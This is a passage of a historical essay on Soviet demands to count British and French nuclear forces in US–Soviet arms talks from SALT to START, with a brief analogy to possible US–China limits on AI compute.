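# Soviet demands to count British and French nuclear forces in arms control, and what they suggest about US–China limits on AI

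## The negotiations, the arsenals and the problem of what to count

An arms control treaty between two states usually allows each of them about the same number of weapons. It is harder to decide what counts as equal when one state also faces the weapons of the other's allies. The Soviet Union was in that position throughout its nuclear negotiations with the United States, which ran with interruptions from 1969 to 1991. Britain and France, both NATO members, had their own nuclear weapons within reach of Soviet cities, while none of the Soviet Union's European allies had any of their own.

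Suppose that a treaty allows the United States and the Soviet Union 1,000 missiles each, and that America's allies own another 150. The Soviet Union then has 1,000 missiles and faces 1,150. Raising the Soviet limit to 1,150 would match the American and allied total, but the Soviet Union would then have 150 more missiles than the United States. As long as the allies keep their missiles, no treaty can set equal limits for the two signatories and also produce equal totals for the two camps.

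Moscow wanted arms limits to take British and French nuclear weapons into account. An extra allowance to offset such weapons is usually called compensation, and the weapons of a state outside a two-party limit are called third-party forces. Soviet negotiators appealed to a principle of "equal security", under which a fair limit must reflect every weapon able to strike the USSR, whoever owns it. Washington, London and Paris rejected the demand.

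### Launchers, warheads and range

Any limit needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change who appears to be ahead. Most of the early agreements counted launchers, which are the silos, submarine tubes or vehicles that fire missiles. A warhead is the nuclear explosive itself, and one missile may carry several. From about 1970 the United States, and a few years later the Soviet Union, began to fit missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which are warheads that travel on one missile and then separate towards different targets. A simpler arrangement, the MRV, scatters several warheads around a single target.

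The first US–Soviet agreement, in 1972, left the Soviet Union with roughly 2,350 missile launchers, built or under construction, against 1,710 American ones. But SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimated in its 1983 yearbook that in 1972 the United States had 5,700 warheads on its missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union 2,500. The American strategic force grew from 4,000 warheads to 10,000 during the 1970s, even though the number of missile launchers was frozen for much of the decade.

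Negotiators counted launchers anyway, because they could check them. Satellite photographs can show a silo, or a submarine in port with its hatches open, but not how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. A treaty that counts warheads therefore has to assign an agreed number to each type of missile or allow inspections.

Weapons were also classed by range. Americans usually called weapons strategic if the two superpowers could use them to strike each other's homelands across an ocean. These were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), heavy bombers and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The shorter range of SLBMs matters less because the submarine can sail towards its target. Intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) were the class below. SIPRI put their range at 1,000 to 5,500 km, while the 1987 INF Treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500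 km.

Geography complicated the question of what to count. An American missile in West Germany needed a range of less than 2,000 km to hit targets in the western Soviet Union. The Soviet SS-20 could fly about 5,000 km and cover all of Western Europe, but it could not reach the United States apart from Alaska. Washington considered both missiles intermediate-range weapons, but Moscow saw the American one as in effect strategic because it could hit Soviet soil, while the SS-20 threatened only America's allies.

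*Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025), written for the PIR Center in Moscow, is the fullest recent survey of the dispute. It traces the disagreement to the opening of the talks in 1969, when the Soviet delegation proposed defining a weapon as strategic if it could strike the other party's homeland, wherever it was launched from. That definition would have included America's forward-based systems, the nuclear aircraft and missiles that the United States kept in or near Europe and Asia within reach of Soviet territory. It also raised the question of why a British missile that could hit Moscow should count for less than an American one.

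The categories also overlapped because intercontinental missiles can hit closer targets. SIPRI noted at least 180 Soviet ICBMs at two sites that had earlier housed missiles for use against Europe. The United States had assigned 400 warheads on its own submarine missiles to NATO's supreme commander for European targets, although those missiles already came under the strategic limits.

Aircraft were harder to count. SIPRI gave the Soviet Su-24 bomber a combat radius of 1,700 km, while Soviet sources put it below 1,000 km. The choice of figure determined whether about 415 Soviet aircraft counted as intermediate-range.

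### The British and French forces

Britain's force hardly changed in size between 1972 and 1983. Its four Resolution-class submarines, which entered service between 1967 and 1969, each had 16 tubes for Polaris A-3 missiles, for a total of 64 missiles. The United States supplied the missiles under a 1962 agreement reached at Nassau, and Britain built the submarines and the warheads. Each missile carried three warheads, probably of 200 kilotons each. Zubenko mistakenly calls these warheads MIRVs. They were MRVs, which could not be aimed at separate targets, so the force had 192 warheads but could attack only 64 targets. A replacement front end called Chevaline, which entered service in the early 1980s, added decoys and hardened warheads to get past Moscow's missile defences, but it still could not aim each warhead separately. Britain also had Vulcan bombers until 1982, though the submarines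 had taken over the main deterrent role by the end of the 1960s.

Britain depended on the United States for its Polaris missiles and committed the force to NATO, whose supreme commander (always an American officer) had charge of its peacetime targeting. But the Nassau agreement let the British government take the submarines back when it judged that "supreme national interests" were at stake, and no captain could fire without the prime minister's authority. Both sides of the later argument over counting the force could therefore cite facts in their favour.

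The French force was younger, more varied and more independent. France had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, though not the alliance. It built its own missiles, and its weapons answered to the French president alone. In 1972 France was still building up this force. It had one missile submarine in service, *Le Redoutable*, with 16 missiles, and had begun the year before to place other missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in southern France. Its Mirage IV bombers dated from 1964. According to Zubenko, the submarine's first missiles had a range of only about 2,500 km, so it would have had to sail to the Norwegian Sea to fire on Moscow.

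By early 1983 France had five submarines with 80 missiles, 18 more missiles in silos, and about 33 Mirage IVs in the bomber role. Each of the 98 missiles carried a single one-megaton warhead, while the three warheads on a British Polaris missile had a combined yield of 600 kilotons. Britain and France together had gone from 80 submarine missiles in 1972 to 144, and the French silos brought the total to 162. The Soviet side later adopted that figure as its claim in the talks on Europe. Both countries also had shorter-range aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs, which complicated the count further, but the argument was mostly about missiles.

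The British and French forces were small compared with the superpowers' arsenals. SIPRI put the two countries' long-range missiles and the Mirage IVs at about 300 deliverable warheads, when the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 18,000 strategic warheads between them. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament, for 29 November 1983, the British government said that Britain had about one strategic missile or bomber for every 30 American ones. The government's figures in Hansard for 25 April 1984 were 2,715 strategic missiles and bombers for the Soviet Union and 1,933 for the United States.

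These small forces could grow, however. Britain had decided to replace Polaris in the 1990s with the American Trident II, a missile with true MIRVs, again on four submarines with 16 tubes each. London would not disclose how many warheads it meant to fit. SIPRI calculated that a cautious Soviet planner would have to assume 14 on each missile, or 896 in all, each with its own target. Under a treaty that counted launchers, the British total would have stayed at 64. France was preparing a submarine missile with six warheads, due to enter service on a sixth submarine in 1985 and to be fitted to four of the older five by 1992.

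### The talks, 1969–1991

The negotiations fall into four rounds. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Talks.

| Talks | What they dealt with | Result | British and French forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1969–1972 | Launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs; missile defences | Treaty on missile defences, and a five-year freeze on launchers. United States: 1,054 ICBMs and up to 710 SLBMs. USSR: 1,618 and up to 950 | Outside the limits; Moscow reserved a claim to compensation in a statement of its own |
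| SALT II, 1972–1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, with a lower limit for missiles with MIRVs | Treaty of June 1979 with equal ceilings. The United States never ratified it, but both sides said they would respect it for the time being | Outside the limits |
| INF, 1981–1983 and 1985–1987 | Intermediate-range weapons, above all missiles on land | Soviet walkout in November 1983; treaty of December 1987 abolishing American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Outside the treaty, after years of Soviet demands to count them |
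| START, 1982–1983 and 1985–1991 | Strategic warheads as well as launchers | Treaty of July 1991: 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side, under agreed counting rules | Outside the limits |

None of these agreements set a numerical limit on British or French weapons. The table omits much of the bargaining, as well as a change in what the numbers meant. SALT I and SALT II set limits high enough for both superpowers to keep adding warheads. In START, both governments proposed cuts, but they started from different units. In 1982 the United States proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union proposed limiting each side to 1,800 missiles and heavy bombers, with an equal but unspecified number of warheads. The same British or French submarine would take up a larger share of a low ceiling than of a high one, and its share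 of a warhead ceiling might differ from its share of a launcher ceiling.

### The SS-20 and NATO's decision of December 1979

The dispute over allied forces was sharpest in the INF talks, which came about because of one Soviet missile, the SS-20. For most of the 1960s and 1970s the Soviet Union had aimed two older missiles at Western Europe, the SS-4 and the SS-5, which entered service in 1959 and 1961. Both were inaccurate, and each carried one large warhead. In 1976–77 it began to replace them with the SS-20, which carried three 150-kiloton MIRVs. Half of these could be expected to land within about 400 metres of the target, against 2,400 metres for the SS-4. The SS-20 was also quicker to fire, because it burned solid fuel, and harder to destroy, because its launcher was mobile. According to American figures, the Soviet Union had 333 SS-20s by early 1983, about two-thirds of them within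 range of Europe and the rest facing Asia.

The SALT agreements did not limit the SS-20, which lacked intercontinental range. In a speech in London in October 1977, West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained that strategic parity between the superpowers made the imbalance in Europe more dangerous. The worry was that if the Soviet Union could devastate Western Europe with missiles that did not threaten the United States, a US president might hesitate to honor the American guarantee, because replying with strategic weapons would bring retaliation on American cities.

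NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and adopted what became known as the dual-track decision (NATO 1979). (Zubenko mistakenly dates the meeting to 12 November.) On one track, the United States would station 572 new single-warhead missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet, slow but very accurate. The Pershing II was fast, and the Soviet Union insisted that it could fly 2,500 km, far enough to reach Moscow from West Germany. The usual Western figure was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow. The first of the new missiles were to be ready in December 1983.

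On the other track, Washington would offer Moscow talks to limit such weapons, and the outcome could change how many NATO needed. The ministers, meeting without France, said the talks should be bilateral and begin with American and Soviet land-based missiles. Any limits had to be verifiable and embody "de jure equality both in ceilings and in rights". With these terms, NATO had settled its own position on British and French weapons before the negotiations began.

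Counting the British and French missiles greatly changed the apparent balance, as two descriptions of it in early 1983 show. Peter Blaker, a British defence minister, told the House of Commons that over 500 of the longer-range Soviet missiles could strike Western Europe and that NATO had no such missiles (Hansard, 1 February 1983). SIPRI, using American figures for the Soviet force, put the ratio of launchers at about 2.5 to 1 in the Soviet Union's favour. The two descriptions differ mainly because SIPRI included the British and French missiles and Blaker did not.

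In another Hansard exchange the same day, Blaker justified leaving them out on the ground that they were strategic weapons and the talks were about intermediate-range ones. That is doubtful by range alone, since Polaris could fly 4,600 km and the French missiles about 3,000 km, which puts them all in SIPRI's intermediate class. It is easier to defend by purpose, since these were Britain's and France's weapons of last resort, and most of them were on submarines, as was a large part of America's strategic force. But the strategic talks were also confined to American and Soviet weapons, so British and French missiles could be excluded from both negotiations.

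The United States and China could face a similar problem if they agreed to equal limits on compute, the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, while middle powers friendly to Washington pooled their chips, talent and money to build advanced AI outside the agreement. China might then ask for an allowance to offset those countries' systems. That demand could prevent a limit, or China could eventually drop it, as the Soviet Union did.

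## The Soviet case for counting British and French forces

On 23 November 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met President Gerald Ford at Vladivostok to settle the outline of SALT II. Ford wanted equal ceilings and told Brezhnev that anything else would be politically impossible in the United States. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, answered that people in the Soviet Union would also ask their leaders questions, about American bases and nuclear-armed ships around Europe and about "the nuclear weapons possessed by France and the UK". Brezhnev had already rejected the idea that France mattered less because of its distance from NATO. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Ford that "it is us and not you whom French missiles can reach".

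The allied missiles were usually the smaller part of the Soviet complaint. An American briefing paper in the Ford Library attributes Moscow's repeated rejection of equal totals to the American lead in forward-based systems. At Vladivostok Brezhnev first raised those systems and geography, and his ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, prompted him to mention third countries as well. But the case for counting British and French weapons can stand on its own. It runs as follows:

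1. A weapon is strategic if it can hit the other side's homeland, wherever its owner launches it from.
2. Britain and France are allies of the United States, and they aim their missiles at the Soviet Union.
3. The Soviet Union has no ally with comparable missiles aimed at the United States.
4. If the two superpowers have equal numbers, the Soviet Union therefore faces more weapons than the United States does.
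5. A fair limit gives both sides equal security. It must therefore make up the difference, either by counting the allied missiles on the American side or by allowing the Soviet Union more of its own.

Most of the Soviet case is fact or arithmetic, but the definition of a strategic weapon is a choice, and so is the idea that a fair treaty should equalise security rather than numbers.

### The view from the receiving end

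The Soviet definition classifies a weapon by what it can hit. A one-megaton warhead would do the same damage to Leningrad whether it came from a silo in southern France or North Dakota.

British and French war plans supported the Soviet claim about targets. Zubenko describes the "Moscow criterion", under which Britain had to be able to retaliate by destroying Moscow, the command system around it and five to ten other large cities. France planned to target the Moscow region with its silo missiles while its submarine sailed into range.

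Both countries also wanted Moscow to take their forces into account. British officials argued that their weapons gave NATO a separate centre of decision in Europe, which Soviet leaders would have to consider. General Beaufre, one of the architects of French nuclear strategy, wrote that a third nuclear power limited the freedom of action of the other two. A Soviet negotiator could reasonably ask why an arms agreement should ignore missiles that Moscow had to consider in planning for war. Similarly, if Cuba had owned four submarines carrying 64 Soviet-built missiles, an American president would probably have struggled to persuade Congress to accept a treaty with Moscow that left them out.

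"Equal security" was a looser idea than equal numbers, and Brezhnev used it in two ways at the same meeting. He first told Ford that people at home would ask him why there was "no equal degree of security". He then proposed 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, with nothing extra to offset the British and French missiles, and called the result "complete equality of security". A few days later Moscow sent Washington its draft of the agreed terms. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal told Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, that the wording on bombers confirmed that Moscow had dropped its claim about forward-based systems. Yet the draft still named "the principle of equality and equal security of both sides" as the basis of the treaty. Soviet leaders could therefore use the phrase to demand extra missiles or to defend an agreement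 without them. The principle did not specify how to calculate the allowance for a given allied force.

Gromyko's appeal to opinion at home was weaker than Ford's, because Soviet leaders did not have to win elections or get a treaty through an independent legislature. They did, however, have to satisfy their generals. Brezhnev told Ford that the military "always want as much as they can get", though he also insisted that Soviet politicians decided policy.

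### American help to the allied forces

Soviet negotiators also objected that the United States was helping its allies improve missiles that a treaty would not count. Britain, which had obtained Polaris through the Nassau agreement, chose the C4 version of its successor, Trident, in 1980 and switched to the more advanced D5, or Trident II, in 1982.

The United States continued to offer Britain and France help while it was negotiating SALT II with the Soviet Union. Kissinger was then President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. In April 1973 his deputy, Scowcroft (1973), reminded him in *British SLBM Upgrade* that Britain was studying four ways to upgrade its submarine force and that Nixon had authorised him to offer all four. On 1 June Nixon offered help to France as well. According to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, he cited an American interest in independent French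 and British nuclear forces and told President Georges Pompidou that the offer carried no "political price". Pompidou agreed to send experts to Washington.

Moscow faced the risk that the United States could accept a ceiling on its own forces and strengthen the Western side through its allies. Negotiators can try to prevent this with a non-circumvention clause, a promise not to get round a treaty's limits through other states, for example by transferring weapons to them. Zubenko writes that Soviet negotiators pressed Washington to halt or limit its nuclear cooperation with Britain and France. Neither SALT agreement contained such a restriction, though American officials reportedly became more cautious about giving technical help during the talks.

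This complaint fits Britain better than France. France's 1971 agreement with the United States on nuclear matters did not cover MIRV technology. France then turned to Britain, but when the French navy asked for British advice on living conditions aboard missile submarines, Washington blocked any reply. The episode supports the Soviet view that the United States had a say in what its allies did with their nuclear knowledge, although here Washington used its influence to hold back a French programme.

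Another response to the complaint about American help would be to ban transfers rather than compensate the Soviet Union. A ban would stop the United States from strengthening the allied forces, but it wouldn't affect the missiles Britain and France already had. An allowance would offset those missiles without stopping further help.

Moscow also wanted protection against growth in the allied forces. In May 1972 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator in SALT I, declared that if America's NATO allies acquired more missile submarines than they then had or were building, the Soviet Union would be entitled to a corresponding increase. Britain later decided to buy Trident missiles and planned to replace its four missile submarines with four new ones. A rule like Semenov's would have allowed the Soviet Union no increase in response, however many more warheads the new missiles carried, because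 it counted only submarines.

### What Kissinger conceded in private

Kissinger thought the United States could accept the kind of allowance Moscow wanted. In October 1974 Brezhnev had proposed to him that each side be allowed 2,400 missiles and bombers by 1985, with the United States limited to 2,200 until then. Before the summit, Helmut Sonnenfeldt attached to his *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)* a briefing paper for Ford in Kissinger's name. In it Kissinger reported that Brezhnev had justified the gap of 200 by pointing to "Allied SLBMs" (submarine-launched ballistic missiles).

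The paper did not dispute that the allied missiles threatened the Soviet Union. Kissinger advised Ford that a limit of 2,200 would barely affect American weapons programmes in the near term. The limit left room for 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 496 Poseidon and 240 Trident missiles on submarines, and 240 B-1 bombers. These total 1,976, so the United States could also have kept more than 200 older weapons. Kissinger thought the main difficulties were that the limits would look unequal for several years and that Washington would be "acknowledging the principle of counting Allied forces".

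Kissinger was blunter in conversation. On 13 November he told Ford that it was "useful to count the British weapons" because the United States had no way of getting to 2,400, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). He seems to have meant that the British missiles gave the United States a respectable reason to accept a lower ceiling. At Vladivostok, Brezhnev asked him about a deal with unequal limits on launchers and on missiles with MIRVs for the whole period. Kissinger replied that from a strategic standpoint he would "personally prefer it", since with equal totals the last 200 American weapons "would not be very good systems". Ford said he agreed on the substance but could not sell unequal totals to Congress or the public.

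Kissinger thought the allowance would do the United States little military harm, but he did not tell Ford in any of these exchanges that the Soviet Union deserved it.

The figure of 200 also poorly matched the British and French forces that Brezhnev cited to justify it. Even in 1983, the two countries had only 144 submarine missiles between them. Brezhnev's proposal would also have let the United States catch up by the end of 1985. Neither ally was planning to disarm, so if their missiles justified a gap in the late 1970s, they would still have justified one then.

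### Would China count too?

If a fair limit must reflect every weapon that can strike the Soviet Union, it must reflect Chinese weapons too. China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border in 1969, and Moscow kept a large army in the east. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* cites an American intelligence report that put 56 Soviet divisions in the Far East in November 1982, against 62 in the western theatre. Kissinger suspected that some of the Soviet strategic force was also meant for use against China. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974) for 10 November, he told Ford he had the impression that Moscow wanted the SS-18, its new heavy missile, for that purpose.

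Georgy Kornienko, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, accepted the implication. He pointed out that there were five nuclear powers, not two, and thought it "quite realistic" that the Soviet Union might have to confront the other four at once.

If that possibility entitles Moscow to match all four, other states can make the same claim, and the claims conflict. Let *A* be the American ceiling, *S* the Soviet ceiling, *F* the combined British and French forces and *C* the Chinese force. Moscow would ask for *S* = *A* + *F* + *C*. The United States might also regard China as a possible enemy. Kissinger told Brezhnev that the last 200 American weapons might perhaps be useful against China. Washington could then ask for *A* = *S* + *C*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *F* + 2*C* = 0, so both demands can be met only if Britain, France and China have no nuclear weapons.

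Soviet negotiators could avoid this result by making the narrower claim that a treaty with the United States should take account of American allies, and at Vladivostok they kept to that claim. Gromyko's list of weapons that the Soviet public would ask about included British and French weapons but no Chinese ones. China was not an American ally, so Moscow would have to deal with it separately.

Brezhnev was trying to deal with it by diplomacy. Earlier that autumn he had proposed to Kissinger that if anyone attacked either superpower or one of its allies with nuclear weapons, the other superpower should come to its aid. Kissinger told Ford that the offer was really directed against China and was unacceptable. Brezhnev raised the idea again at Vladivostok, suggesting that the two countries' arms problem would disappear if they became nuclear allies.

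### Was France on the American side?

If the claim covers only America's allies, it depends on how united those allies were. Zubenko quotes the historian Stephen Millett, who wrote that Soviet leaders regarded the British and French forces as largely integrated systems under American operational command. That was partly true of Britain, which had committed its submarines to NATO but could take them back, and untrue of France, where the president alone controlled the nuclear force. Charles de Gaulle, who as president took France out of NATO's integrated command, had said that the force should deter an "abusive protector" as well as an aggressor. He wanted it to protect France from threats in every direction, including pressure from Washington.

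Brezhnev replied that France could threaten only one of the superpowers with its missiles, whatever its policy. The evidence supports him on this. French submarine missiles could not reach the United States until the 1980s, and Zubenko finds no sign that France planned for a nuclear war with the United States even after that. French independence might also have made the force more worrying to Soviet planners, because a French president could decide to fire when an American president would not.

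But if range were the only criterion, Chinese missiles would count too, since they could also reach Soviet territory. Counting only the forces of American allies would exclude China, but the case for including France would be weaker because France was free to stay out of an American war. The most defensible Soviet position is that a third country's missiles count if they can reach the Soviet Union and their owner would probably fight on the American side. Britain clearly meets that test, and France probably does, since it remained in the alliance and planned its strikes against Soviet targets. It is much more doubtful that China met it in 1974.

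### The Soviet missiles aimed at Britain and France

The Soviet definition had another weakness. It counted a weapon as strategic if it could hit the homeland of either party to the treaty, the United States or the Soviet Union. In SALT, this would have included British and French missiles that could hit Moscow, while leaving out Soviet missiles that could hit London or Paris but not the United States.

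Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, partly met this objection. In a speech on 21 December he offered to cut the Soviet Union's medium-range missile launchers in Europe to the number that Britain and France had, if the United States cancelled its planned deployment of new missiles there. The following summer, the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said he expected Moscow to drop its demand to count British and French missiles. Andropov responded by repeating it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR insists on counting British, French missiles* reported.

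The offer would have equalized only the number of launchers. Britain and France could attack only 162 targets with their 162 missiles, whereas the same number of SS-20s would have carried 486 warheads, each able to hit a separate target. The Soviet Union would also have kept its SS-20s east of the Urals, some of them within range of Western Europe.

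## The American, British and French case against counting them

On 27 August 1983 Andropov wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, about the talks on missiles in Europe. He wanted the talks to take the British force into account "without any consequent obligations for Britain itself", and he told her that this could not damage British interests (Andropov, 1983).

Thatcher refused, and Washington and Paris took the same position. Even if the British and French missiles could stay where they were, counting them would let the Soviet Union keep extra missiles in return, and this was Washington's main objection. London and Paris worried more about what would happen to their own forces later, though they gave different reasons for leaving them out of the count.

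### Washington's rule against compensation

The NATO ministers who approved new American missiles in December 1979 also adopted a classified document on the negotiations. According to *Arms control and British and French nuclear forces* (Schroeder, 1987), the ministers agreed that the INF talks should exclude allied weapons and that the United States should not negotiate compensation for them. Without the ban on compensation, Moscow could have accepted talks about American and Soviet missiles alone and still asked for a larger Soviet share.

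American officials had said much the same since 1969. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation in SALT I, told the Soviet side that he would not harm allies' interests to get an agreement. Kissinger privately thought an allowance was tolerable, but on 24 November 1974 he told reporters that the Vladivostok deal contained "no compensation for forward-based systems and no other compensations". In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan made refusing compensation one of his five criteria for any INF agreement.

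The allies had asked for firm promises that British and French forces would be excluded. Barton's study of the British archives, *"The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies"?*, describes how David Gillmore of the Foreign Office withheld support for a NATO negotiating position in September 1981 until the Americans gave him an assurance. Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department then told the allies that exclusion was "a matter of deep principle" and that they could expect no change.

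One American argument was that the United States could not bargain with weapons it did not command. This was plainly true of the French force. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, called national nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He wanted France to coordinate its nuclear planning through NATO, but de Gaulle refused. McNamara feared that an ally might widen a nuclear war that Washington was trying to keep limited. He would have had no reason to fear this if Washington had controlled the allied weapons.

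At the Vienna summit of June 1979, after Brezhnev had said that other nuclear powers should join the next round of talks, President Jimmy Carter jokingly offered to be responsible for Britain and France if Gromyko would be responsible for China. Gromyko threw up his hands in mock horror.

But Washington could have compensated Moscow for the French missiles without having authority over them. It could have accepted a ceiling 150 missiles below the Soviet one without France's signature, because the concession would have reduced only the American allowance. The United States could not limit allied forces it did not command, but that was not a reason to deny the Soviet Union an allowance for them.

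American officials opposed counting British and French forces, arguing that a treaty between two states should treat the two as equals. Schroeder, then a US Navy lieutenant, objected that "equal security" could entitle the Soviet Union to match all its nuclear-armed adversaries combined, including China. She added that this would reward Moscow for frightening its neighbours into arming themselves.

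Her point about blame would not have persuaded a Soviet negotiator, who had his own account of who started the Cold War. The military objection is stronger. If the United States has 1,000 missiles and its allies have 150, a Soviet ceiling of 1,150 would produce equal totals in a European war that involved all three Western powers. In a crisis over Korea or the Persian Gulf, Britain and France might stay out, and the United States would have 1,000 missiles against the Soviet Union's 1,150. Equal US and Soviet ceilings would remove that disadvantage but leave the Soviet Union outnumbered in Europe. No single Soviet ceiling is fair in both cases, and each government preferred the ceiling that suited it.

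### The allies without nuclear weapons

In the INF talks, an allowance for British and French forces would also have affected some American allies more than others. Moscow offered to keep about as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had if the United States deployed none of its new ones. A Pentagon official, quoted in Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise*, called this "zero missiles for the U.S. and hundreds for them". He was playing on Reagan's "zero option" of 1981, an offer to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles.

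West Germany and Italy had no nuclear weapons of their own. Under the Soviet offer, they would have remained within range of SS-20s, while the missiles that supposedly balanced the SS-20s belonged to Britain and France. Neither country had promised to use its missiles to protect anyone else. Roy Dean, a former Foreign Office official quoted by Schroeder, wrote that Britain "has never pretended" that its force could extend deterrence to the rest of NATO. President François Mitterrand of France raised the same concern in a speech in West Germany in early 1983, which the United Nations (1983) circulated as a disarmament document. He said that whole regions of Europe must not go without an answer to nuclear weapons.

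Many in the West concluded that Moscow was using the demand to divide the alliance. Smith had warned President Nixon during SALT I that the issue might set the United States against its allies. In 1983 Time described the demand as critical to a "NATO-splitting strategy".

Some of the best-known supporters of compensation were West Germans, which this argument would not predict. Barton names Willy Brandt, a former chancellor, and Egon Bahr, who had designed West Germany's policy of reconciliation with the East. In September 1982 a British diplomat in Bonn reported that many people in their party, the Social Democrats, thought NATO should let the Soviet Union keep some SS-20s to offset the British and French missiles. They wanted to keep new American missiles out of their country, and they seem to have found a smaller number of SS-20s more acceptable. Refusing compensation angered West Germans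 who wanted a deal, though accepting it might have alarmed those who doubted the American guarantee.

British ministers also had trouble explaining why Europe needed American missiles. On 1 February 1983 Blaker told the Commons that removing all American land-based intermediate missiles from Europe would defeat the purpose of the 1979 decision, which was to demonstrate American commitment. Yet earlier in the same exchange he had called the zero option the best proposal. It would also have kept the American missiles out, but it would have removed the SS-20s too. Michael Quinlan, the senior policy official at the Ministry of Defence, however, believed that NATO needed weapons between its short-range ones and the strategic forces even if the Soviet Union had no SS-20s.

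### London's minimum deterrent

In her reply to Andropov on 27 September, Thatcher (1983) wrote that the security of Western Europe required equal numbers of intermediate-range weapons for the United States and the Soviet Union, and that NATO had agreed unanimously in 1979 to leave British forces out. She added that the British force was strategic, as the Soviet Union had acknowledged in SALT, and less than three per cent of the size of the Soviet strategic missile and bomber force. She described it as a weapon of last resort and "the minimum necessary for effective deterrence", so she saw no comparison with the SS-20.

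One argument was that Britain's force was already the minimum needed for deterrence. The British government wanted to be sure that, after a Soviet attack, it could still get enough warheads past Moscow's defences to do unacceptable damage. It had four submarines and could expect to have at most three at sea. The Soviet Union could have given up a tenth of its strategic missiles and bombers and kept more than 2,400, but giving up one submarine would have removed a quarter of Britain's force and might have left it unable to keep one on patrol at all times. According to Hansard, Richard Luce, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs on 1 December 1983 that Britain should not, in the circumstances of the time, exchange cuts with a superpower.

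Britain's argument that its force was the smallest one that would work was a good reason to refuse cuts, but Andropov had not asked for any. He wanted to count Britain's 64 missiles and leave them in their submarines. Britain could keep its minimum force and still let the Soviet Union keep missiles to match it. To oppose counting, Thatcher had to use the American argument about equality between the two parties or show that counting would eventually lead to cuts.

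Her figure of three per cent was accurate but depended on the comparison she chose. Sixty-four missiles were 2.4 per cent of the 2,715 strategic missiles and bombers that the British government attributed to the Soviet Union in April 1984. Moscow wanted to compare them with its SS-20s, and they equalled 19 per cent of the 333 in service in early 1983.

The figure also counted launchers, so it would not have changed if Britain had added warheads. Schroeder put the British force at 128 warheads, because the new Chevaline front end carried two per missile where the old one had carried three. She expected Trident to raise the total to 512 in the 1990s, on the same number of missiles. In an October minute headed *Prime Minister's Speech*, Coles (1983) explained why Thatcher's staff had deleted the number of British warheads from a draft. The Ministry of Defence had always opposed publishing the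 number, and if the government gave it now, it would face pressure to do so again with Trident.

The British government was wary even of comparing figures in private. In April 1982 Sir Curtis Keeble, the British ambassador in Moscow, suggested that British and Soviet experts discuss the balance in Europe. Barton found that the Foreign Office rejected the idea, partly because Washington might resent such a discussion and partly because it might draw Britain into the negotiations.

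### Strategic weapons outside the strategic talks

If the British force was strategic, the natural place to discuss it was START, the parallel negotiation on strategic weapons. In the Commons exchange of 1 February 1983, after Blaker said that the INF talks left out Polaris because it was a strategic weapon, the Labour MP Denzil Davies asked whether START would therefore include it. "No, Sir," Blaker replied, according to Hansard. "That has also been made clear." In November 1982, an MP had asked another minister, Douglas Hurd, whether Britain and France would join the negotiations. Hansard records his answer that the British deterrent had "no place in the current negotiations in Geneva", where both sets of talks were under way.

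Blaker's two answers are consistent if both negotiations concerned only American and Soviet weapons. But then the British force would have been left out of the INF talks whether or not it was strategic. Calling it strategic was useful mainly in public, because it seemed to give a technical reason for a decision about whose weapons to discuss.

The label "strategic" was also open to question. Dean relied on SALT II's definition, which he took to be a range of more than 5,500 km, farther than Polaris could fly. But SALT II applied that threshold to land-based missiles and counted submarine missiles whatever their range. Under its rules, the 64 British and 80 French submarine missiles were strategic, while the 18 French missiles in silos, the nearest Western equivalent to the SS-20, were not.

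Dean also cited Semenov's declaration of May 1972 as evidence that Moscow had once treated the British submarines as strategic. Semenov had put British and French submarines in the same class as American ones, but only to support a claim to compensation that the United States had rejected. British officials were therefore accepting his classification without accepting the claim he based on it.

Soviet negotiators changed how they classified British and French missiles when it suited them. In SALT they called the missiles strategic. In the INF talks they took what Sherr, in a study of nuclear arms control in Europe, calls the "theater" position, and treated the same missiles as European weapons comparable to their own SS-20s. Schroeder called this a "no lose" arrangement for Moscow, which could demand compensation in whichever talks were in progress. Western governments could refuse the demand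 in either set of talks.

Some officials who had to defend exclusion found it difficult. In July 1981 Quinlan wrote to Gillmore that Britain's interest in exclusion was "perhaps rather stronger than our logical case for it". In October 1982 the Foreign Office learned that Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator in the INF talks, was having more trouble with the idea of leaving allied forces out. The following summer, The Guardian reported on the dispute in Getler's *"Holes" in Western missile argument* (1983).

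Barton found that the British government opposed merging the INF and START negotiations because it feared this would weaken its claim that a strategic force had no place in talks on intermediate-range weapons. Merged talks would have covered strategic weapons too, so the government could have argued for excluding its force only on the grounds that the force was not American.

### Independence with American missiles

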